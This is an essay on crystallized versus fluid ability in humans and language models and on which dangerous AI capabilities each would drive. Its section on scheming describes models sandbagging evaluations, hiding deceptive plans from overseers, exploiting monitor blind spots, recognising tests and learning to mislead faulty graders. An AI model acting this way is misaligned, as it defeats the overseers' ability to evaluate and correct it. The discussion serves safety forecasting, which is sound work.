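# Crystallized and fluid ability in AI: which dangerous capabilities depend on absorbed knowledge and which on novel reasoning

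## The two abilities in people and in language models

Psychologists who study intelligence distinguish crystallized ability from fluid ability. Crystallized ability is performance that comes from acquired knowledge and practised skill, such as defining a word or doing long division. Fluid ability is performance on problems that the solver must work out on the spot because stored knowledge gives no ready answer. Some writers on AI now apply these terms to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

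The distinction between crystallized and fluid ability matters partly for practical reasons. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm, such as assisting weapons development or breaking into computer systems. If some dangerous capabilities draw mostly on absorbed knowledge and others mostly on novel reasoning, they might appear at different times and call for different precautions. This depends on whether the two abilities can vary independently in models, and a century of research on people gives reasons to think they might.

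### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms in 1943, in a paper on testing adult intelligence. Fluid ability was a general power to perceive relations between any materials, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consisted of habits of judgement in a particular field that fluid ability had built up but that no longer depended on it. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes a 1941 archival letter in which Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows the limits of the living process that made it.

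The idea was at least as much that of Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had tested people after brain surgery. One man who had lost part of the right temporal lobe scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles. Hebb concluded that a single intelligence score was useless for such patients, and that part of adult intelligence is a "store of solutions", which takes reasoning power to build but not to maintain. He presented this as intelligence A and intelligence B at a conference in September 1941, with Cattell in the audience, and weeks later recognised the hypothesis in Cattell's draft. In the published paper, Cattell credited Hebb with two thirds of the theory, but he later insisted that the two had reached it independently. Brown sides with Hebb on the evidence of the letters. Even by Hebb's account, however, Cattell made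 an important contribution by connecting the idea with the statistics of test scores.

### Inferring a factor from test scores

A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from how scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose several hundred people take four tests and their scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Matrix puzzles | Number series |
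|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Number series | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. But a single factor can't account for these correlations. If it did, each test would have a loading, a number for how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. The vocabulary–knowledge correlation times the matrix–series correlation would then equal the vocabulary–matrix correlation times the knowledge–series correlation, because each side multiplies the same four loadings. The first product is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, while the second is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10.

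A model with two factors fits the correlations in the table. If vocabulary and general knowledge each load 0.8 on one factor, and the two kinds of puzzle each load 0.8 on the other, the predicted correlation within each pair is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as in the table. The predicted correlation between tests from different pairs is 0.64 times the correlation between the factors, or 0.32 if the factors correlate at 0.5.

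An analyst can stop there or attribute the 0.5 correlation to a general factor, a single factor on which nearly all the tests in a set depend. If the two lower factors load equally on the general one, each loading is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and each test loads 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57, on the general factor. But any two loadings whose product is 0.5 would fit the table equally well, and so would an explanation in which the two abilities strengthen each other and there is no general factor.

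A factor also describes differences among test-takers. If everyone in the sample had the same fluid ability, no fluid factor would appear, even though everyone used that ability to solve the puzzles.

Cattell tested the theory this way in 1963 with 277 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades. Revelle (2021), in *12 cognitive variables from Cattell (1963)*, lists eight tests of verbal, spatial, reasoning and numerical ability, and four "culture fair" tests built from series, classifications, matrices and topology puzzles. Cattell grouped the tests into factors, then applied factor analysis to those factors. He found two general factors, while Charles Spearman, who first proposed a general factor, had expected one.

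The number of abilities depends on how finely the analyst divides them. John Horn, Cattell's student, widened the set of tests in a 1966 study with Cattell. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, reanalyzed the study's correlations, from 297 people, with modern methods. When the analysis uses two factors, they look like fluid and crystallized ability. Adding a third separates out general speed, a fourth splits visual processing from fluid reasoning, and a fifth divides speed into two. A standard check on how many factors the data can support suggested four, perhaps five.

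Horn eventually counted nine or ten broad abilities and rejected a general factor above them. John Carroll re-analysed 461 data sets for a 1993 book and found much the same broad abilities, but he thought the evidence for a general factor was overwhelming. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory merges their schemes. It has narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Horn and Carroll continued to disagree about the general factor. The designs of most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory.

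### How far the abilities come apart in people

The best evidence that crystallized and fluid ability are distinct is that they age differently. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 American adults on the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The scores below are adjusted for education. A score of 100 is roughly the average for people aged 25 to 34, and one standard deviation is 15 points.

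| Age | Verbal comprehension (crystallized) | Fluid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 100.9 | 101.2 |
| 45–54 | 103.7 | 95.0 |
| 75–79 | 103.5 | 84.5 |
| 85–90 | 94.1 | 78.1 |

By their late seventies, people have lost more than a standard deviation of fluid reasoning but almost none of their verbal ability. The data compare people born in different decades, so some of the gap may reflect upbringing rather than age, but Winter and colleagues point to earlier studies that followed the same birth cohorts over time and found a similar pattern. In their own data, visual-spatial ability follows almost exactly the same decline as fluid reasoning, although CHC theory treats the two as distinct, so abilities that change together with age are not necessarily the same ability.

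Within any age group, though, people who score high on one ability tend to score high on the other. Psychologists call the positive correlation among all mental tests the positive manifold, and Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, count it among the most replicable findings in psychology. People who lose fluid ability fastest in adulthood also tend to gain the least crystallized ability. A tester who knows one of a person's scores can therefore infer a good deal about the other.

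Cattell explained the link with investment theory, which holds that people use fluid ability to learn, and that what they learn accumulates as crystallized ability. Someone with more fluid ability learns more from the same lesson, provided they have access to lessons and the time and interest to learn. On this account, a person's vocabulary score today partly reflects years of past reasoning.

The evidence for Cattell's investment theory is weaker than its intuitive appeal suggests. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that fluid ability at the start did not significantly predict gains in crystallized ability. They also reviewed eight earlier studies that followed young people over time. Most of those that examined the question found that fluid ability predicted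 crystallized gains, and one found the reverse. Scherrer and colleagues judged the overall evidence for investment theory and its successors inconclusive. Research on schooling is more supportive. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* cites large studies and meta-analyses in which fluid intelligence predicts how much students learn.

Fluid and crystallized ability may each help the other to grow. Kievit and colleagues gave a vocabulary test and a matrix test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three explanations: a general factor that drives both scores, investment of reasoning in vocabulary, and "mutualism", in which each ability helps the other. Mutualism fitted the data far better than the other two. People with larger vocabularies gained more on the matrix test, and people who were better at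 matrices gained more vocabulary. The study used only one test for each ability and tested people only twice, so it doesn't settle the question. Fluid ability probably does help people learn, but investment theory's claim that the help goes in only one direction is doubtful.

A correct answer may not show which ability produced it. Horn gave the example of a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the two-legged patients go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? A student who knows algebra writes x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 and gets 100. A child who has never learned algebra may notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, the same as the one-legged patients, and also get 100.

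### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Predicting text well requires facts, grammar, arithmetic and the common steps in proofs and computer programs, so pretraining stores methods as well as information.

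Reasoning training comes later, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, writes out intermediate steps, and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely. The model learns to break a problem into parts, check its work, and start again when an approach fails.

After training, what the system can do also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. It can use more by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing among them. It can also look things up through a search engine or in documents the user supplies.

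In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, Cotton-Barratt (2025) turns this into a working definition. Crystallized intelligence is the performance a system reaches with only a little thinking, for instance in a single pass through the network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement over that baseline when the system uses its full capacity for thought. If a model answers 40 per cent of a set of questions correctly right away and 75 per cent after extended reasoning, its crystallized score is 40 and its fluid score is 35. Similarly, in the Go program AlphaGo, one network proposes a move immediately, and a search through possible continuations improves on the proposal. Training the network on the resulting games then improves its initial proposals, in what Cotton-Barratt calls a knowledge production loop.

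That last step resembles investment, since the results of thinking become stored skill. But the overall order is close to the reverse of Cattell's. His infant starts with fluid ability and no knowledge, whereas a language model absorbs a large amount of text before it has much practice at reasoning.

Anyone who can control how long a model thinks can apply Cotton-Barratt's definition, but it has two drawbacks. A model that already answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly without extra thinking can show a fluid gain of at most 5 points, however well it reasons. The definition also differs from the psychologists' one on routine work. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes many steps, so Cotton-Barratt would count it as fluid, but Cattell would have called it crystallized because the method is a practised skill. From here on, the terms keep their psychological meaning, and the gain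 from extra thinking is treated as one possible measure of fluid ability.

### Where the comparison with people strains

People usually take intelligence tests without reference material, but a model with a search engine can look up what it does not know, and it is unclear whether the result reflects crystallized or fluid ability. Cotton-Barratt counts an outside database as crystallized knowledge, much like a book on a person's shelf. But using a book takes skill in finding the right page, judging whether to trust it and applying it to the problem. Search access matters for safety because, even if a developer keeps a dangerous fact out of a model's training data, the model can still find it if it is available online.

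A second difficulty is that a language model learned everything it does in training, whereas Horn thought fluid ability depended very little on schooling. Reasoning training amounts to intensive practice on problems with checkable answers, so a puzzle that is new to nearly every human test-taker may closely resemble thousands that the model has practised. Like the algebra student in Horn's hospital, the model may be applying a familiar method where an observer sees insight. Whether a problem is novel depends on what the solver has met before, and outsiders can seldom inspect what a model was trained on. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* therefore warns against inferring broad capacities from a model's excellent performance on something like an IQ test. It also cautions that failing an apparently obvious task does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

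Factor studies of language models have a different problem because the models are not independent of one another. Cattell's 277 pupils were separate people, but a sample of models comes from a modest number of companies and often includes several versions of one design, and some models learn from the output of others. The blog post *Crystallized vs Fluid Intelligence in Language Models* describes a common recipe in which a developer generates a huge set of questions and answers with a leading model and trains a smaller model on them. Developers also tend to improve everything at once, so a newer model has usually had both more pretraining and more reasoning training than an older one. Scores on knowledge tests and reasoning tests would then rise together across models even if the two abilities were unrelated within any one model.

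The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark normally measures a model working without human help, but many worries about misuse concern a person working with a model. The relevant measure for these is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. If 20 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 30 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model could contain every relevant fact and still provide no uplift if the novices would have found the same facts anyway, while another model with an ordinary benchmark score might provide a lot because it can identify why an experiment failed.

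## Theoretical arguments about what each ability would make dangerous

Two online essays connect the distinction between crystallized and fluid ability to danger. Cotton-Barratt argues that thinking produces knowledge, which developers can train back into a model, so a system that reasons no better than very able people might still become extremely powerful. The 2026 post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* raises the possibility that models reason poorly outside the areas covered by their training. If so, dangerous capabilities would appear first wherever developers have the most training data. Neither essay reports an experiment, but other researchers have results relevant to some of the claims.

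### The knowledge production loop

Cotton-Barratt's knowledge production loop is easiest to follow in AlphaGo. The developers began with a database of games between expert human players. They trained one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning, and together the networks stored a rough knowledge of good play. The program then played against itself, using search to improve on the networks' proposals. The developers added the finished games to the database and retrained the networks, so the next round of search started from better first guesses. AlphaZero, the successor program, went through the same cycle in Go, chess and shogi, starting with only the rules and no human games.

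Board games suit this process because a computer can play millions of them and the result is always clear. In early 2025 Cotton-Barratt judged that language models were on the borderline of completing the loop. Developers could already train models on the models' own reasoning or rankings of answers, but outside games the feedback was less clear and there were far more possibilities to search. Models had therefore produced little knowledge that was new to human experts. This is no longer true of mathematics and computer security, where AI systems have since made important discoveries. These exceptions fit Cotton-Barratt's explanation, because computers can check many results in both fields and so give clearer feedback.

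Cotton-Barratt imagines two extreme systems to show that even a very powerful AI could have much more of one ability than the other. One reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025, or a bit better, but its training data contains everything civilization would know after a few hundred more years of progress. The other outperforms every human on reasoning tests, with an IQ of perhaps 300, but has only the knowledge available in the year 600.

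These two systems would be dangerous in different ways, though the essay doesn't discuss weapons. A user could ask the library of the future for a weapon that nobody alive could design, and the system could answer without remarkable thinking. The obvious precautions would be to control what goes into the training data and who can query the model. The genius of the year 600 would have no knowledge of viruses or computers. It might be good at manipulating the people it talked to, but it could not help anyone write malicious software until it had learned what software was. Withholding knowledge would protect people from this system only while it could neither read modern books nor run experiments.

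Cotton-Barratt thinks it quite plausible that the loop could produce transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) without strongly superhuman fluid ability. Many AI systems, each reasoning about as well as a gifted person, could work on many problems at once, and developers could train the next generation on the results. Even a much better reasoner would rely on stored knowledge, because working everything out each time is wasteful. Cotton-Barratt also describes another loop, in which research improves fluid ability, but expects that this research would first require accumulating a lot of ordinary knowledge.

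If this is right, a limit on how well models reason does not limit how dangerous they become. It also means that a capability can shift from requiring novel reasoning to requiring only absorbed knowledge. If one advanced system works out a new method of attack through difficult reasoning, and a description of the method gets into the training data of later models, those models need only recall it.

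*You can't skip exploration*, a response to Cotton-Barratt, accepts the loop but treats experiments as its central part. It argues that the output of research depends on how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Choosing well takes "research taste", a feel for which experiments will be informative. People mostly acquire it through experience in a particular field. Better reasoning helps researchers choose and interpret experiments, but even the best reasoner, with all existing human knowledge, would still have to run experiments to discover anything new about how the world behaves. The only partial exception is a field with an accurate simulation, where the experiments can run on a computer. The response concludes that nobody could develop dangerous nanotechnology purely from first principles, and that security agencies might detect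 an attempt by its purchases of equipment and materials. The need for experiments also slows down work on vaccines and other defences.

The need for experiments matters much less in some fields than in others. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run it thousands of times for little more than the cost of computing, while someone developing a physical weapon needs a laboratory, materials and time. The loop should therefore produce dangerous discoveries in computer security earlier than in biology or materials science, even if models reason equally well about all three. This forecast is based on how easy experiments are to run rather than on the difference between crystallized and fluid ability.

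### The "mostly crystallized" hypothesis

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* says its author once expected that a model with human-level scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Models then did very well on the SAT but stayed mediocre at many other things. The post suggests that this happened because training builds crystallized ability much more readily than fluid ability. It places the two at opposite ends of a scale, which runs from shallow rules that work only in familiar situations to a deep understanding of the world and the capacity to invent new tools and concepts on the spot.

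The author uses this to develop a hypothesis called "hungry for domain data". Developers are running out of human-written text, and the research group Epoch AI expects them to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. After that they will need to generate data artificially or collect it in particular fields, which is expensive in some fields. If models also generalize poorly from one field to another, they will improve quickly where data is cheap and slowly everywhere else.

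Under this hypothesis, AI does well at programming, mathematics and digital games, because a computer can set the problems and grade the answers. Business operations might follow, since companies that use AI agents generate data as they go. Protein structure and genomics already have very large datasets. AI does badly in medicine and research on living organisms, because so many processes interact and every observation takes laboratory work. The pattern would also depend partly on spending, since an AI company could decide to fund many experiments in one field. Advanced models might also get around the shortage of data by writing better simulations than people have, or by understanding the principles of a field well enough to solve a hard problem at the first attempt.

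This implies that models should become able to attack computer systems early, and the author thinks they are already superhuman in parts of computer security. Biology is harder to predict. Models might become very good at designing molecules if companies paid for enough data. The author considers this plausible and "highly dual-use", meaning equally suited to beneficial and harmful purposes. The same models might remain poor at predicting what happens inside a living body.

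The post also applies the idea to AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. Forecasters often extrapolate this measure to predict when AI will take over AI research. The author objects that longer tasks offer fewer examples to learn from, and that METR's tasks have fairly definite goals while research is open-ended. Models could complete month-long tasks and still amount to an excellent team of assistants rather than a senior researcher. Companies might then speed up their research about tenfold over several years, which is much slower than in "AI 2027", a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

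The author doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, and gives about 20 per cent credence to worlds in which the shortage of fluid ability seriously slows AI progress compared with the AI Futures Project's median forecasts. The post also lists evidence against this view. Models' chess has improved a lot since 2023, though the number of chess games in their training data has probably changed little. Models also give better answers when they think for longer, which they wouldn't do if they were only applying simple rules.

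### Tests with chess and unfamiliar games

The chess evidence is more favourable to the hypothesis than the post's author assumed. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions. Each of the familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. The researchers created the unfamiliar positions by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on the board at random. They asked each model for its best move, and a chess engine calculated the loss from that move in hundredths of a pawn, with a penalty of 1,000 for an illegal move. The table gives the percentage by which the average loss fell.

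| Change | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 71 | 35 | 9 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 70 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5, minimal to moderate reasoning | 77 | 85 | 65 |

The top two rows match what the "mostly crystallized" hypothesis predicts. New generations of OpenAI's models got much better at positions they had probably seen in training but hardly any better at unfamiliar ones. Illegal moves are even stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. With extended thinking off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 2.2 per cent of familiar positions and 72 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

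The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Reasoning helped least, in relative terms, where the positions were unfamiliar, and GPT-5 used about five times as much text on those positions as on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized. But reasoning's 65 per cent cut in unfamiliar positions is more than ten times what switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 achieved there. GPT-5 still lost about three pawns' worth per move in these positions, which is very poor play, so both readings have some support. The study also has no human players for comparison, and random positions may be harder as well as less familiar.

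The post also proposed testing models on games they had never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with small abstract games that come without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by acting. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In recorded runs, the models repeatedly mistook a new game for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. In one run, Opus cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what a click did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level.

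That pattern looks like crystallized ability getting in the way, but it did not last. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. With that software and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. Weakness at new games is therefore no longer good evidence for the hypothesis. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

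It is less clear which ability improved. With OpenAI's software, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", so extra thinking added only about three points. Cotton-Barratt's definition measures fluid ability by the gain from extra thinking, and by that measure the model showed almost no fluid ability on games designed to require it. One explanation is that playing over many turns is itself a form of thinking, even when the model writes no long chain of reasoning between actions. Another is that training gave the model a practised routine for any small game, such as trying each control, noting what changes and then planning.

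A reader who replied to the "mostly crystallized" post made the second point more generally. Habits of exploring a new situation, and of revising one's beliefs along the way, can also crystallize, especially when a model trains on many kinds of task. What looks like fluid ability would then be a stored skill that applies very widely. The skill would be no less useful or dangerous, but a developer could produce more of it by collecting a wide variety of practice tasks, without data on the particular field where it later causes harm.

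Research on the internal workings of models also suggests that memorizing and generalizing are hard to separate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that models combine memorized fragments, shallow rules of thumb and compact general procedures, sometimes for the same task. In grokking, a network first appears only to memorize its training examples, then, after much more training, abruptly starts to solve examples it has never seen. As this happens, the network usually becomes simpler inside, as if a general rule had replaced a long list of cases. More training data can therefore produce broader ability as well as more facts. The hypothesis that progress depends on data from each separate field holds only to the extent that more data does not broaden ability in this way.

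The post suggests testing this more directly by removing a piece of knowledge from a model and seeing whether the model can rederive it from first principles. This matters for misuse because some developers hope to make models safer by removing dangerous knowledge, which is less effective if a model is good at rederiving what was removed.

### Whether weak reasoning prevents scheming

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that weak fluid ability would be very good news in one respect, because it would make scheming difficult. Scheming is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Developers can test a model regularly, examine its internal workings for signs of deception, use specialized AI systems to oversee it, and secure the computers it runs on. A scheming model would have to keep up its deception despite all these safeguards,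 which might take very good general reasoning. If it had to write out a plan to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test so that its developers underestimate it, an overseer could read the plan. To stay hidden, it would have to do the complicated planning in a single pass through the network.

How much reasoning deception takes depends on how good the overseers are. A model needs little ingenuity to deceive a monitor with an obvious blind spot, and it can learn about many oversight methods from published research in its training data. According to the post, models sometimes recognise that they are probably being tested. Deception might also begin as a habit rather than a plan. If reasoning training rewards a model whenever it convinces a faulty grader that it has finished a task, the model may learn to mislead graders without working out why this is rewarded. Such a habit would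 probably be clumsier than planned deception and easier to catch with varied tests, but it would not depend on fluid ability. The argument is therefore strongest for elaborate, long-running deception against competent overseers.

Readers of the post also worried about what would happen when the period of weak fluid ability ended. One argued that a slowdown would give companies a strong financial reason to seek designs that learn faster from less data. When one succeeded, capabilities would jump, and much of what safety researchers had learned from language models might no longer apply. The post's author shares this concern. By then, companies would have large stocks of data and computing power that a more efficient method could use at once. AI researchers call this an overhang. Steven Byrnes describes an extreme version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), in which a small team with very little computing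 power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

A new training method need not replace everything that came before it, however. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main discoveries behind today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer in 2017 and models that reason in steps before answering in 2024. The essay argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning too, so the question is how many of the later discoveries a new approach would also keep. The most recent one kept almost all of those before it. If the next improvement in fluid ability does the same, existing safety methods are more likely to carry over, but companies may also find it sooner because it takes a smaller discovery. Performance on unfamiliar problems has already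 risen very fast on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's best result in the standard setup went from under 1 per cent with GPT-5.5 to over 60 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

### When one ability can make up for the other

The argument about scheming assumes that no amount of knowledge can make up for poor reasoning. On a compensatory task, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. For example, a student can solve Horn's hospital puzzle with either learned algebra or insight. A conjunctive task can't be done unless every required ability is strong enough. Breaking into an unusual computer network may be conjunctive, if the attacker has to know how such networks normally work and also work out what is different about this one.

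An invented example shows how much this matters for forecasts. Suppose a model has knowledge K = 3 and reasoning R = 0, in arbitrary units. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x increases.

If the chance of success on a compensatory task is s(K + R − 2), the model succeeds with probability s(1), or 0.73. One more unit of either ability raises this to s(2), or 0.88.

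Suppose a task requires both knowledge (K) and reasoning (R), and the chance of success is s(K − 1) × s(R − 1). Here that is 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24. One more unit of knowledge raises the chance to only 0.26, while one more unit of reasoning raises it to 0.44.

Now suppose that knowledge keeps growing while reasoning stays at zero.

| Knowledge (reasoning = 0) | Success, compensatory task | Success, conjunctive task |
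|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

A forecaster who sees knowledge scores rise should expect the danger to rise on the compensatory task. The same forecast would be a false alarm on the conjunctive task, because success there cannot exceed 0.27 until reasoning improves.

A forecaster could make a worse mistake by concluding that the danger had passed when the conjunctive column leveled off. If a new training method raised reasoning from 0 to 3 when knowledge was already at 5, the success rate would rise from 0.26 to 0.86. If knowledge were still at 1, the same improvement would raise it only from 0.13 to 0.44. Knowledge gained during the plateau barely affects the success rate at the time, but it makes the later jump much larger.

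Knowledge scores can still predict success on a conjunctive task if reasoning tends to improve at the same time. Starting again from K = 3 and R = 0, one more unit of both abilities doubles the chance of success, from 0.24 to 0.48. A forecaster who looked only at knowledge would predict well as long as the two abilities rose together, but would have no warning when they stopped doing so.

Evaluators could find out whether a task is compensatory or conjunctive by comparing models with different balances of ability. A model with 1.5 units each of knowledge and reasoning has the same total as one with three units of knowledge and zero units of reasoning. Both would succeed at the compensatory task with probability 0.73. At the conjunctive task, the balanced model would succeed with probability 0.39 and the other with probability 0.24. If developers improve both abilities at once, evaluators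 may struggle to find pairs of models that differ in this way.

The form of the task also affects who gains most from a model's help. Suppose a person and a model working together have the higher of their two levels on each ability, and the model again has K = 3 and R = 0. A strong reasoner with no relevant knowledge (K = 0, R = 3) and a novice with neither ability (K = 0, R = 0) would do as follows.

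| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoner, compensatory task | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Novice, compensatory task | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Strong reasoner, conjunctive task | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Novice, conjunctive task | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The novice gains more from the model than the strong reasoner does on the compensatory task, but less on the conjunctive one. A trial that recruited only novices could therefore find little uplift on a conjunctive task even though the model would help strong reasoners a great deal.

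Most real projects have many steps, which may take different forms. If ten compensatory steps are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten will succeed about 60 per cent of the time, and more knowledge can raise that figure. But if one indispensable step is conjunctive and the model's reasoning stays at zero, the project can succeed at most 27 per cent of the time, however much the model knows, unless a person supplies the reasoning for that step.

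## What the statistics of benchmark scores show

Researchers have used benchmark scores to study whether knowledge and reasoning rise together in AI models. They apply the method Cattell used on his pupils, with models in place of people. Most of these studies find one dominant factor and only faint signs of others. But a dominant factor has several possible explanations, some of which allow for separate abilities.

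### The first factor studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included GPT-3 and several of its successors. Three factors fit the data best and together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The table shows how the factors correlated with comprehension, model size (the logarithm of the number of weights) and instruction tuning (training to follow a user's instructions).

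| | Comprehension | Reasoning | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 1 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | 0.44 | −0.50 |

This partly resembles the human pattern, with two distinct abilities that correlate at 0.51. Comprehension depends more on model size than reasoning does, while reasoning is more closely related to later training. But the comprehension factor is only partly crystallized ability. A test of facts from Wikipedia loads 0.82 on it, and a test of summarizing news articles supplied with the question loads 0.91. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Burnell and colleagues had labelled as domain knowledge, loads on reasoning instead. They suggest this is because a model has to reason in the moment to avoid repeating a stored falsehood.

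The sample was also too small for much confidence. The three-factor model scored 0.26 on a standard measure of misfit, for which psychologists usually want 0.10 or less, but a second analysis using Bayesian methods, which cope better with small samples, found much the same three factors. In the published scores of individual models, two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and the next best model scored 1.04. Those two account for about 78 per cent of the variance in reasoning scores. The factor may therefore describe whatever set two closely related models apart from the other 27, which need not be reasoning in general.

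David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a much larger study in 2024. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, they started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They assigned the leaderboard's tests in advance to four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. This division did not fit the scores acceptably, but a simpler statistical model did. It had a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. Every test loaded heavily on the general factor, at 0.81 on average.

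*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that the general factor represents achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled Cattell's crystallized ability and found little evidence of fluid ability. This is a reasonable guess about systems that learn from text, but the factor analysis doesn't establish it. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests all load on one factor, the loadings cannot show whether that factor is crystallized ability, fluid ability, or neither.

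### One large factor in newer models

The same pattern appears in newer models and with different tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They compared the data with random numbers to decide how many factors to keep, and kept one, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor.

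Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first component has the weights that capture the most variation between models, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar models. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on every major benchmark in the data.

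The second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The component reflects what one company chose to work on, and it doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning.

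Epoch AI also sorted about 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. The small gap is weak evidence about crystallized ability, however, because none of the named categories is knowledge.

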